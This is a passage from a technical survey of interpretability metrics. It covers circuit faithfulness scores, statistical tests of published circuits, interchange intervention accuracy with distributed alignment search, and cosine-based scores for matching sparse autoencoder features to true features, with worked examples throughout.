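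The more detailed circuit does better on the easier completeness tests but no better on the hardest one, the greedy search. It is unclear how much the greedy result should count against it. A complete circuit would pass for every subset, and this one doesn't, but the more and less detailed circuits score about the same under greedy search, so the test doesn't help much in choosing between them.

Completeness has not become a standard score, mostly because of how much computation it takes. Mueller and colleagues consider it intractable unless one already knows which components matter. A less demanding test is to ablate the circuit, run the rest of the network, and check whether it fails at the task. Mueller and colleagues object that a network can fail when only part of the true circuit is removed, so failure does not show that the recovered circuit is complete.

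### Faithfulness as a fraction

A gap of 0.46 is hard to compare across tasks, since a network might have a logit difference of 3.56 on one task and 0.5 on another. Many researchers therefore normalise. If $m$ is the task score, $N$ is the full network and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component ablated, then

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

The numerator is how much the circuit's components add to the score, and the denominator is how much all the network's components add. The ratio is 0 for a circuit that does no better than the fully ablated network and 1 for a circuit that matches the full network. The 87% for the IOI circuit equals this ratio if the fully ablated network has no preference between the names, so that $m(\varnothing)=0$.

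$f$ can be less than 0 or greater than 1. It exceeds 1 when the circuit scores higher than the full network, which can happen if the circuit leaves out components that work against the answer, such as negative name movers. It is negative when the circuit scores lower than the fully ablated network, as a circuit containing only negative name movers might.

A small denominator can also produce extreme values, especially if one computes $f$ for each prompt and then averages. Suppose the network's components add 4.0 to the score on one prompt and 0.2 on another, and the circuit's components add 4.0 and 1.2. The ratios are 1 and 6, which average 3.5. Averaging the scores before dividing gives 5.2/4.2, or about 1.24. The circuit overshoots by only 1.0, on the second prompt, but averaging the ratios makes it look much less faithful because that prompt's denominator is so small.

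Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, used the per-prompt average to score circuits of sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70m, a small language model. They studied sentences whose beginnings allow two readings. "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, if the politician signed the bill, or with "was", if the bill is the subject of what follows. A circuit of 65 features for sentences like this one had a faithfulness of 3.48, and a circuit of 155 features for a related type had a faithfulness of 0.20.

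Hanna and Mueller take both values as signs that their circuits lack important features, and they report that getting close to 1 takes many hundreds of features. Small denominators may also partly explain the 3.48, since the sentences are ambiguous and the network's own preference is probably weak on some of them. The scores also depend on their decision to include every feature from the embedding and the first layer, even those that didn't pass their selection threshold. They did this because many of these features only detect a word that occurs in a single example.

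### Scoring a method at many sizes

Methods that rank edges can return a circuit of any size, so a comparison at one size partly reflects where the researcher set the threshold. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure $f$ across sizes. Plotting $f(C_k)$ against $k$ gives a faithfulness curve, where $C_k$ is the circuit a method returns when it may use a fraction $k$ of the network's edges. A good method should find small circuits that are faithful, so its curve should rise early.

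They summarise the curve with two numbers, because researchers had been using faithfulness for two different purposes. Some wanted the components that help the network do the task. Others wanted every component that affects the task, including those that make it worse. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) suits the first purpose and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) the second:

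$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

CPR is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and the line $f=1$, and 0 is best. A circuit with $f=1.2$ raises CPR more than one with $f=1$, but for CMD it has an error of 0.2, the same as a circuit with $f=0.8$.

Mueller and colleagues compare circuits made of different units by converting the units to edges. Including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges, and including one of a node's $d$ neurons counts as including $1/d$ of those edges.

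Nobody can measure $f$ at every size, so they use ten: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. They join neighbouring points with straight lines and add up the areas underneath (the trapezoidal rule). This is the same as taking a weighted sum in which each size counts for half the distance between its two neighbours, or half the distance to its only neighbour at either end:

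| Share of edges | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.0005 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.0075 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.075 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

If a method's circuits recover nothing until they include the whole network, then $f=0$ at the first nine sizes and $f=1$ at the last. The error $|1-f|$ is 1 at the first nine sizes, whose weights sum to 0.749, and 0 at the last. CMD is therefore about 0.75, and CPR is 0.25.

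That is close to what random circuits score in the benchmark. When Mueller and colleagues gave every edge a random importance, CMD was between 0.68 and 0.75 across the models and tasks. A circuit method would score 0.68 if its half-size circuit recovered only about 17% of the behaviour and its smaller ones recovered nothing. A CMD of 0.7 is thus about as bad as guessing, although it might suggest partial success because 0 is perfect. When the half-size and smaller circuits recover nothing, CMD is still well below 1 because the trapezoidal rule draws a straight line from $f=0$ at half the edges to $f=1$ at all of them. If the real curve stayed at 0 until the last edge, the true area would be 1.

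The weights matter more for good methods. The three sizes below 1% have a combined weight of 0.0065, while the 20% and 50% circuits together have 0.6. Yet the IOI reference contains about 3% of the edges in its graph, and the Greater-Than reference contains 0.8%. A method that fails completely at every size up to 2% and is perfect from 5% onwards gets a CMD of 0.034. A method that is perfect everywhere except at 50%, where its circuit overshoots to $f=1.1$, gets 0.04 and so ranks lower, even though anyone who wants a circuit small enough to study would prefer it.

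Methods with similarly good CMD scores can therefore differ greatly in faithfulness at the circuit sizes people care about, so the faithfulness curve is more informative than its area. Integrating over the logarithm of circuit size would weight the ten sizes more evenly, since they are roughly evenly spaced on that scale.

### Testing the published circuits

A faithfulness score of 0.87 has no built-in threshold for deciding whether it is high enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. Five were the reference circuits from the previous section. The sixth, which Conmy and colleagues' automated search found in a two-layer model, continues repeated sequences, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

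Three of their tests are strict. The equivalence test asks whether circuit and network are equally likely to outperform each other. If $s$ is the task score on a prompt $x$ with answer $y$, the circuit passes unless the data rule out

$$\Big|\,P\big(s(C(x),y)>s(M(x),y)\big)-\tfrac12\,\Big|<0.1.$$

Put differently, the circuit should score higher than the network on somewhere between 40% and 60% of prompts.

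The independence test runs the network without the circuit. If the circuit contained all the relevant information, the remainder's score on a prompt should be statistically independent of the full network's score on that prompt. Shi and colleagues measure the dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which can detect both linear and non-linear relationships. They then shuffle the network's scores many times to see how large a value would arise by chance.

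The minimality test checks for unnecessary edges by measuring how much the circuit's score changes when each edge is removed. To judge whether a change is large, Shi and colleagues add a random path from input to output to the circuit, remove one of the new edges, and record the effect. They repeat this 1,000 to 10,000 times. The added edges are presumably useless, so removing a necessary edge should change the score more than removing at least 90% of them does. The circuit fails if any edge clearly falls short of this threshold, after a correction for the number of edges tested.

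| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Prompts where circuit beats network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" (compiled) | pass | pass | pass | – |
| List reversal (compiled) | pass | pass | pass | – |
| Repeated sequences | fail | pass | pass | 3% |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass | 10% |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail | 24% |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail | 7% |

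The compiled circuits pass all six of their tests, and the circuits from trained networks pass three of twelve. The second count may be too high, because Shi and colleagues list Docstring as minimal in their main results but write in an appendix that only the repeated-sequence and compiled circuits pass. They add that fewer than half of Docstring's edges stand out from the random ones.

Each strict test has a weakness that affects what a pass or failure means. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the full model but ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scored slightly lower on every prompt would fail, while one that scored much higher and much lower equally often would pass. The test also can't handle a perfect copy, because neither the circuit nor the model ever outscores the other. Shi and colleagues therefore count the compiled circuits as passing by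 construction.

A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data do not show a difference, so a small dataset makes passing easier. The repeated-sequence circuit passed the independence test with a $p$-value of 0.67 on a dataset of 40 sequences. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests would miss a real difference.

Shi and colleagues' minimality test conflicts with Wang and colleagues' criterion of the same name. It removes one edge from an otherwise intact circuit, so every edge of $C_1\cup C_2$ in the toy network would count as unnecessary. The IOI circuit has redundant heads, and it passes the older criterion but fails the newer one. The two groups also tested different units. Wang and colleagues tested heads, whereas Shi and colleagues tested edges from a list that Conmy and colleagues made by joining whole classes of heads to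 each other. Some of those edges may never have been part of the original claim.

Shi and colleagues removed edges in order of importance, starting with the least important, and could delete about half of the Greater-Than circuit and about a fifth of the IOI circuit with little effect on faithfulness. For IOI, faithfulness rose and fell as they removed edges, which they attribute to components such as the negative name movers. Researchers use both circuits as references for computing precision and recall, so if a method left out half of the Greater-Than edges, its recall could fall by half with little loss of faithfulness.

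Two less strict tests compare the circuits with random ones. A circuit passes one of them, the sufficiency test, if it is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits of a chosen size. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the network's edges. The Docstring and repeated-sequence circuits passed against random circuits with 30% of the edges.

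Beating random circuits is a low standard for a large candidate, because almost every random circuit will be missing something that the candidate has. If each edge had an independent 90% chance of inclusion, a random circuit would contain all 1,041 edges of the IOI circuit about once in $10^{48}$ draws, compared with once in 50 for Docstring's 37 edges. Shi and colleagues draw whole paths, so their odds are different.

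The partial necessity test checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits from trained networks pass when the random circuits are drawn from outside the candidate circuit, but Docstring fails when they are drawn from the whole network. Shi and colleagues also found that, for IOI and Greater-Than, ablating the circuit moved the behaviour further from the original network's than ablating everything did. This happened with resample ablation but not with zero ablation. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by.

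### A circuit that outscores its network

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) applied Wang and colleagues' criteria to a much larger model, Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 attention heads. The prompts list sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after complaints, and end with a new sentence for the model to label. The task score, or margin, is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. The heads they identified include "readers", which copy labels from examples that resemble the new sentence, and "brakes", which lower the score of the label that appeared most recently.

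To test faithfulness, Gao and Gao kept the named heads and replaced the output of every other head with its output on a similar prompt. They did this only at the final position, where the model produces its answer. The computation at earlier positions stayed intact, so the test covers how the model reads its examples but not how it stores them. Their first full set had 79 heads. Later experiments with ordinary words as labels added 110, for a total of 189.

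They report changes from the intact margin, along with the results of keeping no heads. That is enough to compute $f$ for two kinds of label, short symbol-like words such as "foo" and rarer invented ones such as "zorp":

| Heads kept | Margin, symbol labels | $f$ | Margin, rare labels | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 1 | 1.14 | 1 |
| Named set of 189 | 1.44 | 2.29 | 2.40 | 2.33 |
| Named set of 79 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
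| Random set of about 79 | −0.10 | 0.06 | 0.16 | −0.03 |
| None | −0.14 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |

Gao and Gao say the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin. In the runs shown here, the heads keep 49% for symbol labels and 59% for rare ones, and with average outputs as replacements they keep 60% and 77%. The sample is small, and for symbol labels the confidence interval would allow an $f$ from about 0.3 to 0.9. Still, the random set recovers almost nothing, so the named heads clearly matter. The score also depends on the replacement values. An earlier version of the test took them from badly matched prompts, and the 79 heads then appeared to beat the intact model on symbol labels by 0.49, when they actually fall short by 0.28.

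The 189 heads more than double the intact model's margin. Gao and Gao see this as evidence that their circuit is complete in the layers where the mechanism operates, because removing the remaining heads in those layers only raises the margin. This is a good argument if the aim is to find the components that let the model do the task. As an explanation of the model's behaviour, however, the larger circuit is worse than the smaller one. Its distance from the model, $|1-f|$, is about 1.3, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 for the 79 heads and exactly 1 for keeping no heads. The heads left out of the larger set also reduce the margin on balance, so an explanation of why the model's margin is 0.55 and not 1.44 would have to include them.

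Neither result amounts to completeness in the original sense, which would require removing the same heads from circuit and model and comparing the two.

On minimality, removing any single head changed the margin by at most 0.14, and removing any single reader changed it by at most 0.09, but removing twenty readers together lowered it by 0.74. Gao and Gao say the individual effects are small because no head directly adds more than 0.2 to the answer. They concede that a head might still count as necessary under Wang and colleagues' criterion once others are removed, but they did not test this.

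## Scoring the match to a known algorithm: interchange intervention accuracy

Suppose a method finds the components that a language model uses to add 17 and 25, and the model still answers 42 when those components run alone. The model might be carrying a one from the ones column to the tens column, or it might be estimating the rough size of the sum and working out the last digit separately. Overlap and faithfulness scores would be the same in both cases, because neither depends on what the components compute. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers write down an algorithm with named variables and change the value of one variable. They check whether changing its supposed counterpart in the network changes the answer in the same way.

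Geiger and colleagues argue that the interventions show how the network actually produces its behaviour, so the interpretation is "not a story about the reasoning a neural network might use".

### Causal abstraction and alignment

The score is based on causal abstraction, a theory in which both the algorithm and the network are causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of others. Intervening on a variable means overriding its rule and setting its value directly. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if corresponding interventions on the two always have corresponding effects.

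An alignment specifies what corresponds to what. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) defines it, an alignment divides the network's variables into non-overlapping blocks, with one block $\Pi_X$ for each variable $X$ of the algorithm and one for whatever is left over. Each $\Pi_X$ has a map $\pi_X$ that translates the block's activations into a value of $X$. Together, these maps translate a state of the network into a state of the algorithm; call this translation $\tau$. They also translate an intervention $i$ on whole blocks into an intervention $\omega(i)$ on the algorithm. The algorithm $H$ is an abstraction of the network $L$ if

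$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i))=\mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every such $i$. In other words, running the altered network and translating the result gives the same state as running the altered algorithm.

In an example from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), one variable of the algorithm records whether two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal. The network has one unit that outputs $\max(0,x_1-x_2)$ and another that outputs $\max(0,x_2-x_1)$. If the inputs are equal, both units are zero; otherwise, exactly one is positive. The block for the equality variable therefore contains both units, and its map checks whether they have the same value.

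In most networks, nobody knows in advance which activations stand for which value of a variable. An interchange intervention avoids this problem by taking activations from the network's run on a source input and putting them into its run on a base input, as in interchange intervention training. The researcher has to specify which activations hold the variable but doesn't need to know how they encode it. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), the blocks and the maps for the input variables determine the rest of the alignment.

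### Swapping a carry

Mueller and colleagues test an algorithm for two-digit addition that adds the ones digits, sets a carry variable to 1 if their sum exceeds 9 and to 0 otherwise, and adds the carry to the tens digits. On the base input 17 + 25, the ones digits sum to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. On the source input 30 + 47, the ones digits sum to 7, so the carry is 0. If we rerun the algorithm on 17 + 25 with the carry from the source, the tens digit is 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the answer is 32.

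We record the activations that supposedly hold the carry while the network processes "30+47=", and paste them into its run on "17+25=". The trial succeeds if the network now answers 32, which is 17+25 without the carry. An answer of 42 suggests that the activations have no effect, and 77 suggests that they hold the finished answer to 30+47. An answer of 72 suggests that they hold the tens digit of the sum instead of the carry.

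Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of trials that succeed. For a variable $V$ and a set $D$ of pairs of base $b$ and source $s$,

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf 1\big[\mathrm{IntInv}(\text{algorithm},b,s,V)=\mathrm{IntInv}(\text{network},b,s,\Pi(V))\big],$$

where IntInv is again the output after the swap and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. *PLOT* (2026), which still uses IIA as its score, leaves the meaning of "agree" to the task. Most tasks require the same output token. For the IOI task, where the algorithm predicts a logit difference, Mueller and colleagues report a squared error instead.

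### Learning which directions to swap

The formula takes $\Pi(V)$ as given, but trained networks rarely keep a variable in its own set of neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network trained on an equality task in which no set of neurons matched the algorithm's variables. Rotating the activation space revealed the match.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, learns such a rotation. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the activation vectors for the base and the source at one layer and token position, and let $U$ be a matrix whose $k$ columns are orthogonal unit vectors. The swap produces

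$$h'=h_b+UU^{\top}(h_s-h_b).$$

The new vector has the source's values along the $k$ directions in $U$ and the base's values along all others. DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts $U$ by gradient descent to make the network's output after the swap match the algorithm's as closely as possible. Mueller and colleagues use 16 directions for the carry. Since DAS trains $U$ on nearly the same quantity that IIA measures, the score is informative only on pairs outside the training data.

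### Swapping the parts that should not matter

IIA can miss parts outside the alignment that affect the output. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, a network computes $3x+2$ with three nodes, only one of which is aligned. Say the aligned node outputs $3x+2$ and the other two output $x$ and $-x$. The last two cancel, so the network is always right. Swapping the aligned node always gives the correct result for the source, so IIA is 100%. But if we swap only the node that outputs $x$, it no longer cancels with $-x$ and the answer is wrong.

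Strict IIA covers this case by measuring the share of trials in which the output stays the same when we swap a part that the alignment leaves out. InterpBench's main models score 100% on both IIA and strict IIA, but strict IIA is harder to use on an ordinary language model because the algorithm has to account for everything in the network that affects the task. For example, swapping the components that compute the ones digit of a sum ought to change the answer, so an alignment that covers only the carry would fail however good it was.

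### Results on language models

MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, has a track for locating causal variables in language models. For grade-school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), the proposed algorithm first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up the letter at that position. The source question has its correct option in a different position, different letters, or both. For example, the base question might have options A to D with the fourth correct, and the source question might have options Q to T with the second correct. Swapping in the source's position should make the model answer B, the second letter of the base question. Swapping in the source's answer letter should make it answer R.

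They compare five ways of choosing what to swap. The simplest method swaps the whole vector, and DAS learns new directions. The other three learn a mask that selects individual neurons (here, single dimensions of the vector), principal components, or latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They test each method at every layer and keep the best of a few token positions. The table shows IIA in percent, averaged over layers and kinds of pair, with the best layer in parentheses.

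| What is swapped | Answer position, Gemma-2 2B | Answer position, Llama-3.1 8B | Carry, Gemma-2 2B | Carry, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 76 (88) | 74 (84) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 63 (80) | 69 (82) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Selected principal components | 64 (81) | 72 (83) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| Selected SAE latents | 54 (70) | 55 (67) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
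| Whole vector | 43 (74) | 47 (72) | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |

DAS scores highest on the answer's position, as expected, because it is the only method that fits its directions to the variable. SAE latents average 9 to 14 points below plain neurons there, and they don't beat neurons on the carry either. This may be partly because an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly. Mueller and colleagues leave the part that the SAE misses at its base value, so if some of the variable is in that part, no choice of latents can swap it.

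They take the multiple-choice results as strong evidence for their algorithm. For the carry variable, they consider Gemma-2's results to be at chance and see only faint signs of success in Llama-3.1. These models may have no such variable, or may represent it in a way that linear methods can't find.

### What an IIA of 80% means

The small network for "p and q" described earlier has an IIA of 81.25%, since 26 of its 32 swaps give the right output. If we had aligned both variables with units that have no effect on the output, no swap would change the network's answer. The IIA would still be 75%, because the algorithm's answer stays the same in 24 of the 32 cases. If we rescale so that 75% becomes 0 and 100% becomes 1, the actual alignment scores only 0.25.

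This kind of baseline depends on the choice of test pairs. For the answer's position, Mueller and colleagues average over pairs that change the position, the letters, or both. A swap with no effect succeeds only when the position stays the same, and a swap that copies the source's finished answer succeeds only when the letters stay the same. Each would score about 33% if the three kinds of pairs count equally. DAS scores 76%, far above both baselines.

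The scores for the carry look much worse when compared with the baselines. Half of the pairs are random, and in about half of those the base and the source have the same carry, so a swap with no effect succeeds. In the other half of all pairs, the carry always differs, as it does for base 17 + 75 and source 11 + 71, so such a swap always fails. Its overall score is therefore about 25%.

Copying the source's finished answer does better. That answer is 82, which is also what the algorithm gives for 17 + 75 when the carry is 0. Copying succeeds on all the pairs of this kind and almost none of the random ones, so it scores about 50% without any carry variable. Swapping Llama-3.1's whole vector reached 45% at the best layer, and the DAS average of 54% isn't much higher. Mueller and colleagues noticed that the carry seemed to appear in Llama-3.1's middle layers with the matched pairs, but that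 the swaps failed completely with random pairs. They think the activations probably hold the tens digit of the answer.

The scores also leave out the model's mistakes, because Mueller and colleagues keep only pairs in which the model answers both inputs correctly. Gemma-2 gets 65% of the additions right, so its carry scores exclude at least a third of the task. An algorithm that predicts the effects of swaps on the remaining pairs may not explain the model's wrong answers.

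The average score over layers and the best layer's score can both be misleading. The average includes layers where the model has not computed the variable yet, so an average of 76% doesn't mean that the alignment fails a quarter of the time where the variable is present. The best layer's score can be trivially high. Swapping the whole vector at the last layer and last token replaces the model's answer with the source's, so it always scores 100% for the answer-letter variable. Picking the best of dozens of layers also inflates the score when there are few test questions, and the public test set for MIB's simplest multiple-choice task has only 50.

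*Finding Alignments* notes that an algorithm is an "$\alpha$-on-average" approximate abstraction of the network exactly when its IIA is $\alpha$, so the term doesn't make imperfect matches easier to interpret. An IIA of 80% means that the algorithm correctly predicts the outcome of 80% of the swaps tested, not that 80% of the mechanism is right. The failures need not be random. If they all occurred on sums above 99, for instance, the network would probably be using a different method for those sums. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory also doesn't specify which interventions to test, so two researchers can report different IIAs for the same alignment without either making a mistake.

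### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

DAS only rotates the activation space, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function. One applies the function to the activations, swaps some of the resulting coordinates, and applies the inverse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if this function is unrestricted, then under fairly weak assumptions any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task.

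The result depends mainly on two of the assumptions. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, and some activation vector must exist for every possible output. Roughly, the first lets a flexible enough map work out the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's variable, and store it in its own coordinate. The second lets the inverse map turn the swapped coordinates into activations that produce whatever answer the algorithm requires, so the map can implement the algorithm even if the network does not.

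Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with an invertible neural network. They used an IOI algorithm with one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. On Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the task, the learned maps reached 100% IIA. They also tested a small network that takes two pairs of inputs and checks whether both pairs, or neither, contain equal items. With random weights, IIA was over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

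Accuracy stayed at about 50% for an algorithm that stores the first input itself instead of a comparison. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps. The IOI maps also failed when the test sentences contained names that were absent from training.

One reply is to specify the permitted maps as part of the claim. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a suitable class of maps. They knew of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks can do so. Sutter and colleagues' results give some support to preferring linear maps. In the largest Pythia model they tested, rotations, which are linear, came close to perfect IIA only after full training, and their scores roughly tracked the model's accuracy on the task. But the rotations sometimes scored higher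 than the model's own accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps on these grounds.

Another reply is to require that maps generalise to inputs that differ systematically from the training data, as the failure on new names suggests. MIB's private IOI test set does this with new names and objects. An ordinary held-out sample isn't enough, because the maps for networks with random weights passed that test. A more direct control would be to fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights and report both scores.

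*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports MIB results for two more flexible versions of DAS, both entered by one team. The simpler one adds a tanh function, which squeezes each value into the range from −1 to 1, and the other also adds a small feed-forward network. The largest gains were on RAVEL, where the model answers questions about a city's country, continent or language. Average IIA in Llama-3.1 rose by 8 to 12 points, including from 58% to 70% for the country. A 12-point gain is substantial because half of RAVEL's questions concern an attribute other than the swapped one, so a swap with no effect already scores at least 50%. The gains were at most 4 points on MIB's simplest multiple-choice task. There was no gain on the carry, where the tanh version scored 53% and plain DAS scored 54%.

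If flexibility alone produced high scores, the carry score should have risen too, although the team didn't submit the larger map for that task. On RAVEL, the larger map did no better than the tanh version. Arad and colleagues write that the feed-forward part is active only during training, so the final swap may use an ordinary linear subspace, and the gains would then come from a better search for that subspace. They still warn that the map may be learning the variable itself, and they ask for more controls.

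### Directions the network does not use

Linear maps can also find variables that aren't there. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises a dispute about this that began in 2023. Makelov and colleagues argued that swapping along a learned direction can change the output through a normally dormant pathway.

Take an activation with two coordinates. The first is −1 or 1 depending on the input, but no later component reads it. The second controls the output but is 0 on every input. Swapping either coordinate alone does nothing, because the first has no effect and the second never differs. Now swap along the diagonal $u=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, with base $(-1,0)$ and source $(1,0)$. The DAS formula gives

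$$(-1,0)+uu^{\top}(2,0)=(-1,0)+(1,1)=(0,1).$$

The second coordinate is now 1, so the output changes. The network never connects the two coordinates, but the diagonal looks like a variable that depends on the input and controls the output.

Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine variable can have the same geometry. Earlier layers may write a variable along one direction while later layers read it along a slightly different one, so part of the true direction has no effect downstream. The presence of an unread component therefore isn't enough to show that a result is an illusion. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.)

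Sutter and colleagues argue that the problem is broader than dormant pathways. Their parasite features join two directions, one that separates the inputs and another that steers the output. Both may be active in normal operation, even though the network doesn't use the first to set the second. They prove that invertible linear maps can find such features under certain conditions, and that rotations can too under stricter ones. In practice, they rotated the vector and then applied a linear map to two of its coordinates. In the language model Pythia-1b, this was enough to make a subject's gender control whether the verb is singular or plural ("the man is" but "the woman are"), although a competent model of English should have no such variable.

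They did the same with the carry in Llama-3.1. Rotations alone can't align it well, but the slightly more flexible map can control it. The model normally gets 99.1% of the additions right. It still gets 98.8% right with the two learned dimensions ablated, and an average of 99.12% with random pairs ablated. Addition therefore barely depends on the learned dimensions, even though they can change the answer. Sutter and colleagues note that later components may have compensated for the ablation, so this is strong evidence but not proof.

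They also moved activations around the two-dimensional plane and recorded the model's output at each point. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, activations from unmodified prompts lie in the region that produces their own verb form. For the two parasite features, the unmodified activations all lie in a region where the output doesn't change, and the direction that separates them is perpendicular to the one that changes the output.

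The same method can also use the direction that detects a carry to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no correct addition algorithm would do. This suggests checking any high IIA by fitting the same kind of map to a deliberately wrong algorithm, which takes little extra work. If the wrong algorithm scores about as well, the original result is weak evidence that the network uses the proposed algorithm.

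## Scoring learned features by matching them to true ones

All the scores so far start from a task the network performs. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained only on activations, and nobody specifies in advance which concepts it should find. Researchers usually judge a latent by collecting inputs that activate it and asking a person or a language model whether those inputs have something in common. SAEs can do well on this test without learning much. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAEs with some parts held at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

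With synthetic activations, researchers can instead measure the angle between each true direction and the nearest learned one, without judging whether anything looks meaningful. A close match almost never happens by chance. In 100 dimensions, the chance that any of 3,200 random directions has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with a given true direction is less than one in $10^{19}$.

### From cosines to a score

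Mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) comes from the AI safety company Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge. They generated activations from 512 directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and trained SAEs to reconstruct them. An SAE can learn the true directions in any order, so they compared each true feature with its closest match. With $d_i$ for the $N$ true features and $w_j$ for the learned directions (the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$),

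$$\text{MMCS}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\,\cos(d_i,w_j).$$

With a suitable sparsity penalty, the SAEs recovered the features almost completely, and *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced the result.

Suppose an SAE learns three directions, and their cosines with three true features are:

| | Learned 1 | Learned 2 | Learned 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
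| True B | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| True C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

The largest values in the rows are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, so MMCS is 0.88. The score is high even though the first learned direction is the best match for both A and B, and the second resembles none of the features.

We can also take the maxima the other way, by finding the closest true feature for each learned direction, which gives 0.90, 0.30 and 0.95, with a mean of 0.72. The true-to-learned mean is similar to recall because it falls when a true feature has no counterpart, while the learned-to-true mean is similar to precision because it falls when a learned direction matches no true feature. If the dictionaries differ in size, the two means also average different numbers of values. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* compares SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, which gives 768 maxima in one direction and 1,536 in the other.

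A one-to-one matching allows each learned direction to count for only one true feature. The Hungarian algorithm finds the matching with the largest total cosine. Here it pairs A with 1, B with 2 and C with 3, for a mean of 2.15/3, or 0.72. A simpler, greedy approach is to take the closest pair, set it aside, and repeat, as Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016) did in *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery*. This can miss the best matching. If one feature has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with two learned directions, and another has 0.85 and 0.1 with the same two, the greedy approach takes the 0.9 first and is left with the 0.1, while the best matching uses 0.8 and 0.85.

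Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call the one-to-one score the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), a name from independent component analysis, although it averages cosines. For $L$ learned directions,

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\max_{\text{matchings}}\ \sum_{(i,j)}|\cos(d_i,w_j)|.$$

In the example, MCC scores B as missing, while MMCS scores it as nearly found. The geometry suggests something in between. The first learned direction is within 26° of A and 37° of B, so A and B are at most 63° apart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.46. They are probably related concepts that the SAE has partly merged. A later section discusses how much credit partial merging deserves.

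### What each score leaves out

The scores disagree most when the dictionary has duplicates or is the wrong size. The table shows this for five possible dictionaries, given 100 orthogonal true features in 100 dimensions. The last column is a uniqueness score that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report alongside MCC. It is the number of different true features that are the best match for at least one latent, divided by the number of latents.

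| Dictionary | MMCS | Learned to true | MCC | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 features once | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All 100 features twice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| All 100 features and 100 random directions | 1 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 50 features once | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 features twice | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

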